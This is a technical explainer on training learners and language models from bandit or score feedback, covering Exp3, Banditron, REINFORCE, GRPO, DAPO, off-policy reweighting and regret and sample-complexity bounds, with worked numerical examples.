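Small steps don't remove the risk. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2024) notes that Exp3 has low regret on average, but that its regret can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, with a probability that doesn't shrink over time. In such a run the learner never settles on a good output. One remedy is to divide by $p(a) + \beta$ instead of $p(a)$, where $\beta$ is a small constant. With $\beta = 0.05$, an output with loss 0.9 and probability 0.01 gets an estimate of 15 instead of 90. This makes the estimates slightly too low on average, but far less erratic.

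### Banditron

Exp3 as described ignores the input. Banditron, the algorithm by Kakade and colleagues that learns from correct guesses, applies importance weighting to a classifier that uses the picture to choose a label. In *Learning Multiclass Classifier Under Noisy Bandit Feedback*, Agarwal and Manwani (2020) present Banditron alongside its full-information counterpart, the perceptron. Both algorithms represent the picture as a list of numbers $x$ and keep a row of weights for each label. When its highest-scoring label is wrong, the perceptron adds $x$ to the correct label's row and subtracts $x$ from the wrong label's row.

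Banditron isn't given the right label, so it sometimes guesses at random. Suppose it scores "dog" highest for the fox and spreads 20% of its probability evenly over the four labels. It then guesses "dog" with probability 0.85 and each other label with probability 0.05. It subtracts $x$ from the "dog" row whichever label it guesses. In the 5% of rounds when it guesses "fox" and the overseer confirms it, it also adds $x/0.05 = 20x$ to the "fox" row. The "fox" row therefore gains $x$ per round on average, as in the perceptron, but it gains nothing in 19 rounds out of 20 and 20 times the perceptron's update in the other.

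Overseers also make mistakes. Agarwal and Manwani correct for this when the error rates are known. If the overseer calls a wrong label right with probability $\rho_0$ and a right label wrong with probability $\rho_1$, the learner replaces "right" with $(1-\rho_0)/(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$ and "wrong" with $-\rho_0/(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$. These average out to 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The replacements are 1.125 and −0.125 when both error rates are 10%, and 3 and −2 when both are 40%, so more overseer errors mean larger corrections and noisier updates. The rates can be hard to estimate. In a test on handwritten digits where both were 40%, the method estimated $\rho_1$ at 51%, which more than doubles the size of both replacements.

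### The policy gradient

Exp3 and Banditron both need a list of possible outputs, and nobody can list every essay. The *policy gradient* needs only the essay that the model wrote. Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters and $R(y)$ the reward for response $y$. The trainer wants to raise the average reward $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) R(y)$. Differentiating it, and using the fact that $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, gives

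$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The last expression is an average over the model's own responses. The trainer can therefore estimate it from one sampled response and its score, then change the parameters to make that response more likely, in proportion to the score. The trainer must differentiate the policy's probabilities but not the reward. This method also uses importance weighting, since the derivative of the logarithm divides by $\pi_\theta(y)$. REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm of this kind.

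In the four-output example, let the reward be 1 minus the loss, so the rewards are 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the learner produces the third output, which is the worst, the formula still raises that output's logit because 0.1 is positive. With a step size of 1, its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.27.

A *baseline* fixes this. The trainer subtracts a number $b$ from the reward, often an average of recent rewards, and the difference $R(y) - b$ is the *advantage*. With $b = 0.45$, the average of the four rewards, the third output has an advantage of −0.35. Its probability falls to 0.19 and the others rise to 0.27. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because

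$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it only reduces the variance, although the improvement can be substantial.

Next-word training fits the same formula. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that cross-entropy is a policy gradient in which the right token gets a reward of $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave it, and every other token gets zero. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.001, its reward is 1,000. With right-or-wrong scores, the reward for a correct guess is 1 however unlikely it was, so the average push towards this token is 1,000 times weaker.

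Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this hinders training. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with full labels and then with right-or-wrong scores. The classifier improved steadily with labels but made no meaningful progress with REINFORCE, even with 1,024 guesses per photograph. A classifier that guesses at random will get at least one of 1,024 right about 64% of the time, so a shortage of correct guesses can't fully explain this. REINFORCE divides the total push by the number of guesses, so one success among 1,024 has very little effect. Tajwar and colleagues' alternative, MaxRL, divides by the number of successes, which approximates the missing $1/\pi$. With 1,024 guesses, it closely tracked training on labels. That is a good result if a computer checks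 the guesses, but a human overseer would have to give 1,024 verdicts per photograph instead of one label.

### Scoring a group of attempts

For language models, a convenient baseline is the score of the model's other attempts at the same problem. The best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first appeared in the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. The model makes $G$ attempts, and attempt $i$ gets the advantage

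$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek uses this method because the group replaces the second network, typically as large as the model itself, that earlier methods used to estimate the baseline.

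Some trainers leave each attempt out of its own baseline, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In the same group, the average over the other seven attempts is 1/7 for a correct attempt and 2/7 for a wrong one, so their advantages are +0.86 and −0.29. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantage of a rare success, to roughly 10 when the model succeeds once in 100 attempts.

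An advantage measures only how an attempt compares with its group. *CoRPO* (2025) objects that, with graded scores, training reinforces a wrong answer whenever it scores above the group's average. Suppose an overseer gives three flawed emails scores of −0.9, −0.9 and −0.3. The third gets a positive advantage, so the model becomes more likely to write it again. *CoRPO* holds that a failed attempt should never get a positive signal, but this seems too strict in general. A model that can't yet write a good email may only be able to improve by first writing less bad ones. The objection is strongest when partial credit is unreliable, as it may be with an AI judge, or when even the least bad email is one that nobody should send.

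### When every attempt gets the same score

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) assumes independent attempts with success rate $p$, so a group of $G$ attempts has probability $(1-p)^G$ of all failing and $p^G$ of all succeeding. With eight attempts, about 17% of groups produce no signal at a success rate of 1 in 5, 66% at 1 in 20, and 92% at 1 in 100. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore treats success rates from 0.2 to 0.8 as the useful range, where at least 83.2% of groups contain both a success and a failure.

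A case in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) shows how single scores can hide differences between failures. A model attempted a programming problem eight times. Four attempts reached the length limit without running any code, and a fifth reached it after one failed run. The other three ran code until they had no turns left, then settled on an algorithm that tracked the wrong information. A human reviewer would give different advice for the two groups, but all eight attempts scored zero and the gradient was exactly zero.

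Subtracting the mean partly causes this. If a wrong answer scored −1 and the trainer used the raw scores, the model would become less likely to repeat its eight failures, much as Exp3 became less likely to choose the third output. But this would help the model much less than it helped Exp3, which had only four outputs to choose from, because ruling out eight programs leaves almost all the bad ones.

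The problem is common on hard tasks. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard problem set within 16 attempts. The paper's remedy is to give the model the beginning of a worked solution, long enough that it sometimes succeeds. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because a worse model will fail on more problems whatever made it worse.

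Better evidence comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and academic partners. It discards groups in which every attempt has the same score and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. *DAPO* added its changes one after another, so the eight-point gain may depend on the earlier changes. A discarded group wastes only computing time if an automatic checker does the scoring, but it also wastes 16 judgements if a person does.

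### Noisy updates

The policy gradient estimate is right on average, but the estimate from any single batch can point well away from that average. In *Lecture 4* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that reinforcement learning is orders of magnitude noisier than supervised learning. One measure of this noise is the batch size beyond which more data helps little. It is in the thousands for supervised learning, but reached millions of game steps when OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, so averaging over four times as many scores halves the typical error.

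Some of the noise comes from how the trainer assigns scores. DAPO's training setup originally penalised any response that hit the length limit, so a sound argument could earn the same score as a wrong one because it was too long. Ignoring those responses, without changing how the model learned from the rest, raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%.

Without a second network to judge individual words, every word in a response gets the same advantage. Training on a correct solution that contains a pointless detour therefore makes the detour more likely too. Over many attempts this partly corrects itself, because if the detour appears as often in failures as in successes, the failures make it less likely again.

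### Loss of variety

Training on scores tends to make a model's outputs more alike. In DAPO's first runs, the responses within some groups became nearly identical. This worsens the problem of equal scores, since nearly identical responses usually succeed or fail together. It also gives the overseer fewer distinct outputs to judge.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the loss to reinforcing correct attempts. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only its correct attempts in one run and only its wrong attempts in another. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once.

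| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |

After training on successes alone, the model could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved with enough tries. Rewarding one correct answer raises its probability and lowers that of all other answers, including other correct ones. Penalising a wrong answer spreads its probability among the alternatives, with more going to those that were already likely. The decline did not appear on every test. On the 2025 AIME, the GRPO model still beat the untrained one at 256 attempts, by 50.0% to 46.7%, but that is a difference of only one problem on a 30-problem exam.

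*SPS* (2026) seems to contradict this account, because it attributes the loss of variety to penalties. Both can be right, because a penalty can preserve variety when it falls on a likely output and reduce it when it falls on an unlikely one. Suppose three words have probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A policy-gradient step of size 1 that penalises the first gives 0.88, 0.08 and 0.03, which is slightly more even. The same step against the third gives 0.96, 0.03 and 0.005. The second word loses half its probability, although the model never sampled it, because the step boosts the most likely word the most.

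Researchers haven't settled on one cause for this loss of variety. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists explanations based on the limits trainers place on each update, the network's architecture and the dynamics of training, and proposes another, that variance accumulates over long runs. Training a model to imitate example answers can also reduce variety. In the board-game experiments of *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), imitation often removed more variety than the gain in accuracy required, and showing the model several optimal moves for each position only partly helped.

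More randomness doesn't always help, however. Wu and colleagues, who recast next-word training as a policy gradient, also varied how sharply that training concentrated a model's probabilities. Models with more concentrated probabilities improved more when later trained on scores. Spreading a model's attempts over more nonsense adds variety but doesn't produce more good answers.

### Copying features that don't matter

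A model trained on answers by the lawyer in the tenants' advice service will pick up her habits of wording along with the law. The push on the logit of each word she wrote is $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave that word. A word given probability 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while one given 0.001 gets nearly 1. Her answers therefore have the strongest effect at the words the model gave low probability. Such a word may come from a statute that was new to the model, or it may be a typing error or one of her pet phrases, and the loss function treats them all alike.

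More model answers from the same lawyer won't fix this, because they will contain the same phrases. More scores do help with the detours a system picks up in single-score training, provided the scores don't favour them. But if the lawyer gives slightly higher marks to replies that sound like her own, the policy gradient will reinforce her style as well.

### Learning from old scores

A service that has run for a year may have thousands of scored outputs from an older policy. The trainer would like to use them to judge a new policy without asking the overseer for more. If the log records the probability with which the old policy chose each output, importance weighting gives an estimate of the new policy's average loss from $n$ logged scores:

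$$\hat L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x_i)}\,\ell_i.$$

On average, the old probabilities cancel, leaving the loss under the new policy. This works only if the old policy had some chance of producing every output the new one might produce.

Suppose the old policy never produced the first of the four outputs and gave the others probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The new policy gives the four outputs probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its true average loss is 0.34, but the estimate from the log averages 0.20, because the first output never appears in the log and its loss is counted as zero. A trainer who minimises this estimate will push the policy towards outputs the old policy never produced.

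If the same log contains rewards instead of losses, the error reverses. The new policy's true average reward is 0.66 but the estimate is 0.10, so untried outputs look worthless. Whether training favours or avoids untried outputs therefore depends on a choice of sign and has nothing to do with their quality. The trainer can detect the problem because the ratios in the formula should average 1, and here they average 0.3. Dividing the estimate by that average removes the dependence on sign but gives a loss of 0.67, which amounts to assuming that the untried output is as bad as the others.

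A small probability is nearly as bad as a probability of zero. If the old policy produced the first output once in 1,000 times, each appearance gets a weight of 700, and a log of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of not containing it. Weights are more extreme for long texts, because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new policy makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the response gets a weight of about 145.

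Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, avoids such weights by reusing scores only briefly. It uses a separate ratio for each token, usually updates the model between one and four times on each batch, and then collects new outputs. Lambert puts the maximum at about six passes through a batch, after which the policy has moved too far. PPO also leaves a token's score out of the update once the token's ratio has moved past a limit, typically 0.8 or 1.2, in the direction the score favours.

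These limits keep the policy close to outputs that have scores, but they also slow the rise of rare outputs. The DAPO paper points out that a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the updates stop raising it, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its limit is 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1. DAPO raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability, which made the model's responses more varied.

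A system that always gives its most likely answer leaves the least useful log. It chose each logged output with probability 1 and every alternative with probability 0, so reweighting can't show how a different answer would have done. If the system had followed Banditron's rule and given each of four labels a probability of at least 0.05, no weight could exceed 20. The trainer has to add this randomness and record the probabilities while the old system is still running.

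## Estimating how many scores are needed

How many scores a system needs depends on how many outputs it could produce and on how much a score for one output reveals about the others. Learning theory has formulas that give fairly precise answers for small, well-defined problems, but they give impractically large numbers for text. Training on scores does improve language models, so it must rely on something these formulas leave out.

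### Ten thousand outputs and a million rounds

Suppose a system chooses among $K$ outputs in each of $T$ rounds, with every loss between 0 and 1. Theorists measure the difficulty of this problem by its *minimax regret*, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee for every sequence of losses. Leaving out constant factors, Alon and colleagues give this as $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ with full-information feedback and $\sqrt{KT}$ with bandit feedback.

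Guarantees for particular algorithms include the constants. Hedge has regret of at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$, a textbook theorem that *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates. For Exp3, the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives a bound of $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. With 10,000 outputs and a million rounds, the bounds are about 2,100 for Hedge and 430,000 for Exp3. Hedge therefore loses at most about 0.002 more per round, on average, than the best fixed output, compared with at most 0.43 for Exp3. Guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.01 per round takes about 46,000 rounds with Hedge and 1.8 billion with Exp3.

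Exp3's actual regret may be well below its guarantee. But the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves that no bandit learner can guarantee less than $\sqrt{KT}/20$. Here that lower bound is 5,000, more than twice Hedge's figure.

The factor $K$ arises because the scores are divided among the outputs. A million rounds give each of 10,000 outputs an average of 100 scores. Suppose one output succeeds 60% of the time and the others succeed half the time. After 100 tries each, about 280 of the ordinary outputs will have had 60 or more successes by luck, so the learner can't tell which output is better. If it never identifies the better one, it loses 0.1 per round, or 100,000 in total, which equals $\sqrt{KT}$. Dropping obvious failures early can reduce this loss, but only by a constant factor. With full-information feedback, every output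 has a million scores, and even the luckiest of 10,000 identical outputs would finish only about 0.002 above its true success rate.

These figures assume feedback in every round. If the overseer gives feedback in only $m$ of the $T$ rounds, chosen at random, the survey gives regret of order $T\sqrt{(\ln K)/m}$ for full loss functions and $T\sqrt{K/m}$ for single scores. Dividing by $T$ gives an average regret that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so a service with ten times as many users needs no more reviews to reach the same average quality, although its total loss will be ten times as large. With 1,000 reviews and 10,000 possible outputs, the average is about 0.1 for full loss functions. For single scores the formula gives 3.2, which guarantees nothing because the average can't exceed 1.

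### Mistakes in classification

In classification, theorists compare the learner with the best rule in a class $H$. Daniely and Halbertal divide the best achievable error rate with bandit feedback by the best achievable with full information. With $K$ labels, this ratio is at most $8K\log K$ in the *realizable* case, where some rule in $H$ makes no mistakes, and roughly $\sqrt{K}$ in the *agnostic* case, where no such rule is assumed to exist.

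A memory test shows where the realizable factor comes from. Suppose a system has to learn which of ten labels belongs to each of 100 unrelated pictures. If the overseer names the right label after each attempt, the system makes at most one mistake per picture. If the overseer only says "wrong", the system averages 4.5 wrong guesses per picture before finding the label. Filmus and colleagues removed the logarithm for learners that randomise their guesses, reducing the factor to order $K$. They also found problems where a learner that never randomises makes about $K$ times as many mistakes as one that does, because an adversary can predict its next guess and make sure it is wrong.

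The agnostic factor of $\sqrt{K}$ matches the difference between $\sqrt{KT}$ and $\sqrt{T}$. However, the proof that it was unavoidable used inputs with many correct labels. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, worked out what happens when each input has only one. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is

$$\min\left(|H| + \sqrt{T},\ \sqrt{KT\log|H|}\right),$$

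where $|H|$ is the number of rules in the class. With 10,000 labels, a million rounds and 1,000 rules, this gives about 2,000, much the same as with full information. With a million rules it gives about 370,000, so the learner pays the full price of bandit feedback.

Importance weighting explains why the number of scores needed for a small class of rules need not grow with the number of labels, $K$. The average squared estimate for a label with loss $\ell$ and probability $p$ is $\ell^2/p$. Rarely chosen labels contribute less to the regret, so the relevant noise is $\ell^2/p$ multiplied by $p$ and summed over the labels, which is the sum of the $\ell^2$. If every wrong label has loss 1 and the right one has loss 0, this sum is $K-1$. Subtracting 1 from every loss doesn't change the regret, because it affects all rules equally. The right label then has loss −1 and the others have 0, so the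 sum is 1 however many labels there are.

A lucky guess now produces a huge negative loss estimate. A correct label guessed with probability 0.0001 gets an estimated loss of −10,000, which could shift almost all the probability to the rules that chose it. Erez and colleagues add a penalty that prevents any rule's probability from more than doubling in one round, which adds the $|H|$ term to the regret.

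Large classes also need many scores because they can contain a rare but valuable rule. Suppose there are 10 equally common kinds of input, a default label that is right a third of the time, and 10,000 other labels. For one kind of input, one of the other labels is right two thirds of the time, but the learner doesn't know which input or which label. A learner that always gives the default label loses a third of a point on average whenever that input comes up, or about 33,000 points over a million rounds. A learner that searches has 100,000 combinations of input and label to try and loses about a third of a point on each try, so a complete search also loses about 33,000 points.

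### Scores needed for a finished classifier

Regret counts every bad output during training. If nobody uses those outputs, the trainer may care only about the finished system. The *sample complexity* is the number of rounds needed to produce, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier whose error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best rule in $H$.

With correct labels, the number of examples needed is of order $\log(|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. With yes-or-no feedback, the obvious method, guessing among the $K$ labels at random, takes $K$ times as many rounds. *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the factor $K/\varepsilon^2$ with $1/\varepsilon^2 + K^9$. This helps only when $\varepsilon$ is extremely small, since $K^9$ is about 260 trillion for 40 labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual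 Bandits* (Erez, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the factor to $1/\varepsilon^2 + K/\varepsilon$ and proved that it can't be improved much further.

Suppose the tenants' advice service wants a classifier that assigns each question to one of 40 legal topics, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The table compares this with a harder problem. All figures omit constants and the factor $\log(|H|/\delta)$, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

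| Feedback and method | 40 labels, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 10,000 labels, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 400 | 10,000 |
| Yes or no, best method | 1,200 | 1,010,000 |
| Yes or no, random guesses | 16,000 | 100,000,000 |

For the 40 topics, yes-or-no feedback takes about three times as many rounds as labeling does, so it is worth using only if the lawyer can answer "is this about deposits?" in under a third of the time she needs to pick from the list. For 10,000 labels, it takes about 100 times as many rounds. *Fast Rates* describes the disadvantage of bandit feedback as disappearing when $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, but $\varepsilon$ must be well below $1/K$, which is 0.01% for 10,000 labels.

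The method in *Fast Rates* has two phases. In the first, the learner guesses at random and keeps the pictures it labeled correctly, since it now knows their labels. It uses these to find a mixture of rules that gives the right label a reasonable probability on most pictures. In the second phase, it draws half its guesses from this mixture and half at random, so importance weighting rarely divides by a very small probability when a guess is correct. The remaining term $K/\varepsilon$ reflects the secret combination again. If a label matters for only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the learner waits about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds for each chance to test one of $K$ candidates.

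If some rule in $H$ is perfect, fewer rounds are enough. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the number needed for nearly every class of rules, up to logarithmic factors. With correct labels, that number depends roughly on how many inputs have labels that can vary independently of the rest. With yes-or-no feedback, it depends on the total number of alternative labels at those inputs. Suppose three kinds of picture have 2, 5 and 10 possible labels. The count is 3 with correct labels and 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 with yes-or-no feedback. Dividing by $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives 300 and 1,400 rounds.

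The ListCascade algorithm first guesses among all $K$ labels and uses its correct guesses to train a model that narrows the possible labels for each picture to about half. It then guesses only from these shorter lists, so it is right about twice as often, and it repeats the process until each picture has one label left. With 10,000 labels, this takes about 14 halvings.

### The cost of high confidence

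Anyone responsible for a system will want $\delta$, the chance that training misses its target, to be small. Reducing $\delta$ often requires few extra scores, because it only adds a term $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ to the number needed. *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) constructs a problem where it requires many more. The problem resembles having 100 codebooks, only one of which is in use. Each label names a codebook and a binary digit. If the learner guesses "codebook 7, digit 1" and is wrong, it has ruled out something about codebook 7 but learned nothing about the other 99, so it has to collect evidence against each codebook separately.

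With $n$ codebooks, the number of rounds grows like

$$\frac{n\min(n, \ln(1/\delta)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 100 codebooks, reducing the chance of failure from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million makes training take about ten times as many rounds. If the confidence requirement added to the number of rounds instead of multiplying it, the increase would be about 12%. Real tasks may not scale this badly. But Zhang, Yang and Wang also show that two classes with identical counts of alternative labels can need very different numbers of rounds, so a trainer can't work out from those counts alone how many more rounds higher confidence will take.

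### Questions about groups of labels

A yes-or-no question can cover several labels. In the fox example, "is it a wild animal?" splits the four labels into two pairs. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies learners that may ask one such question about each picture, chosen from a fixed list. If every question on the list names a single label, this is ordinary bandit feedback.

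Identifying one of 10,000 labels can take 9,999 questions if each is about a single label, but only 14 if each halves the candidates. Hutton and colleagues replace the number of alternative labels with a measure of how many permitted questions it takes to tell them apart. They call the total the *query dimension*, $D$. For the three kinds of picture with 2, 5 and 10 labels, $D$ is about 7.5 if the learner may ask about any group of labels. This is between the count of 3 when the learner is given the correct labels and the count of 14 when it may ask about only one label at a time.

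The number of rounds is at least of order $D/\varepsilon$ and at most of order $D^2/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. The bounds differ because the learner can ask only one question about each picture. It has to predict the answers to its other questions from what it has learned about other pictures, and errors in those predictions can eliminate the right label. If some permitted question always divides the remaining candidates fairly evenly, order $D/\varepsilon$ rounds are enough.

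An overseer can probably answer "is this about money?" as quickly as "is this about deposits?", so when a trainer has to use yes-or-no questions, broad ones are a good use of the overseer's time early on. A broad question stops being useful once its answer would be the same for every remaining candidate.

### When one score reveals other losses

In some problems, scoring one output reveals something about all of them. Suppose an essay's loss is a weighted sum of 20 measurable features, and only the weights are unknown. If the scores contain no errors, scoring 20 sufficiently different essays determines the weights, and therefore the loss of every other essay. Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade studied linear problems like this in 2007, with weights that can change every round. For $d$ features, their algorithm's regret was worse than full-information regret by a factor of about $d$,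 regardless of the number of outputs. They conjectured that the best possible factor was $\sqrt{d}$, but Ohad Shamir later showed that the best possible factor can be as large as $d$.

Feedback graphs, the drawings of outputs and arrows introduced by Mannor and Shamir, allow a more general account. The important quantity is the *independence number* $\alpha$, the size of the largest set of outputs in which scoring one never reveals the loss of another. Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, proved that regret of order

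$$\sqrt{\alpha T\left(1 + \ln(K/\alpha)\right)}$$

is achievable when the arrows run in both directions. The table applies this to 10,000 outputs and a million rounds, leaving out constants.

| What one score reveals | $\alpha$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Every output's loss | 1 | 3,200 |
| The losses in one of 50 groups | 50 | 17,700 |
| One output's loss | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The regret is lower still if some output is nearly always good. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces $T$ with $L^*$, the total loss of the best fixed output, and obtains regret of order $\sqrt{\alpha L^*} + \alpha$. If the best output loses 10,000 points in a million rounds, then with 50 groups this is about 760, compared with 7,100 for $\sqrt{\alpha T}$.

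A learner doesn't always see the loss of its own output. Alon and colleagues imagine a police officer who picks one of $K$ places to stand each day and later reads a report of every crime committed. The officer never finds out whether standing there prevented a crime. The regret still has the same order as with full information, because the officer learns about each place on days spent elsewhere.

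Other gaps in feedback increase regret more. The apple grower who tastes only the apples he discards still has regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$, because one taste reveals the losses of both shipping and discarding. If he could ship to either of two markets with different standards, his regret would grow like $T^{2/3}$. Shipping to one market reveals nothing about the other, so he can compare them only by discarding apples that may be good. Over a million apples, ignoring constants, his regret would be 10,000 instead of 1,000.

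An overseer who incurs a loss for every review and learns nothing from unreviewed outputs is in a similar position. Suppose each review adds as much loss as the worst possible output. Then $m$ reviews add $m$, and the remaining regret is about $T/\sqrt{m}$, ignoring the logarithm. The total is smallest when $m$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, or roughly 10,000 reviews for a million outputs. Ten times as many outputs would justify about 4.6 times as many reviews.

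*Partial monitoring* is more general, because the learner receives a signal that need not be a loss. For example, a shop that sets a price learns whether the customer bought the item, but not the most they would have paid. Partial monitoring also covers comparisons. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) includes a problem in which the learner picks two outputs and sees only the difference between them.

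*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed a classification of problems with finitely many outputs and signals. The minimax regret is either zero or grows like $\sqrt{T}$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$, up to logarithmic factors. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) calls these cases trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. A problem is hopeless when no available signal distinguishes a good output from a bad one. If a company judges its system only by complaints, and customers never complain about convincing false answers, more traffic will not help the system learn to avoid them.

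### Why the formulas fail for text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, possible texts of 100 words. Under bandit feedback, a regret bound of $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ possible texts and $T$ rounds is no better than losing every round until $T$ exceeds $K$, so it guarantees nothing before about round $10^{470}$. Identifying one text with questions that each halve the candidates would take 1,561 answers, and nobody could phrase most of those questions.

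The number of texts would hardly matter if the learner could see the loss of every text. The natural logarithm of $10^{470}$ is about 1,082, so Hedge's regret over a million rounds would be at most about 23,000, or 0.023 per round. But nobody can grade $10^{470}$ texts, so training on model answers uses a substitute loss.

Training on single scores relies on structure shared between outputs. When an overseer marks down an invented deadline, the network becomes less likely to invent deadlines in other replies too. In a feedback graph, this would make $\alpha$ much smaller than $K$. The model in *Online learning with noisy side observations* (2026) is a closer fit. In it, choosing one output gives imprecise evidence about others, and an "effective independence number" replaces $K$. That number is hard to find for a language model because nobody knows which replies are informative about which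 others. Even a known $\alpha$ might not give a usable estimate. According to *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs: The True Shape of Regret* (2023), the rate $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ is reliable when $T$ is large compared with $\alpha^3$, but can be far from the best achievable when $T$ is small.

Training on scores also needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. A model that chooses between two words at each of 100 positions can write $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different replies. But if good replies have a total probability of one tenth, the model will write one in every ten attempts on average, regardless of how many bad replies are possible.

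A low starting probability for a good output slows learning much more under bandit feedback than under full information. If Hedge, which uses full information, starts with unequal weights, the $\ln K$ in its guarantee becomes $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the starting probability of the output it is compared with. A bandit learner needs $1/p$ attempts on average just to produce that output once. For $p$ = 1 in 1,000, $\ln(1/p)$ is about 7 and $1/p$ is 1,000.

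### Assumptions that neural networks break

Most of the classification results above apply only to a class of rules that is finite or has a finite measure of complexity. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each is finite, but it can represent up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ rules. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the sample-complexity formula gives about a trillion examples, even with correct labels. The small Llama model that Hu and colleagues trained needed about 200 single scores to solve its one problem reliably. The formula's figure is so high because it covers every possible rule and the worst possible data, whereas a trained network is already more likely to produce sensible replies.

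In other respects the theory is too optimistic. Zhang, Yang and Wang assume the learner has unlimited computing power, and *Fast Rates* assumes a procedure that always finds the best-fitting rule in the class. Gradient training makes small changes to one network and may never reach a better rule that fits the same scores. Many of the bandit algorithms also keep some minimum probability on every option so that they don't abandon a good one too early, but sampling from a language model doesn't guarantee such a minimum.

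The faster rates also depend on each input having only one or a few correct labels. Erez, Chen and colleagues replace the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in their formula with $s/\varepsilon^2$, where $s$ is an upper limit on the total reward, summed over all possible outputs for an input. For a classification task $s$ is 1, but for an essay question it is extremely large, because so many different essays would earn a good mark. The bound is then useless, even though a good answer is easier to find when there are many.

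The sample-complexity results assume that training inputs come from the same fixed distribution as later ones, which is false if users change their questions in response to the system's replies. The regret results drop that assumption, but many of them require the losses to be fixed before learning begins. An overseer who becomes stricter as the replies improve violates that requirement.

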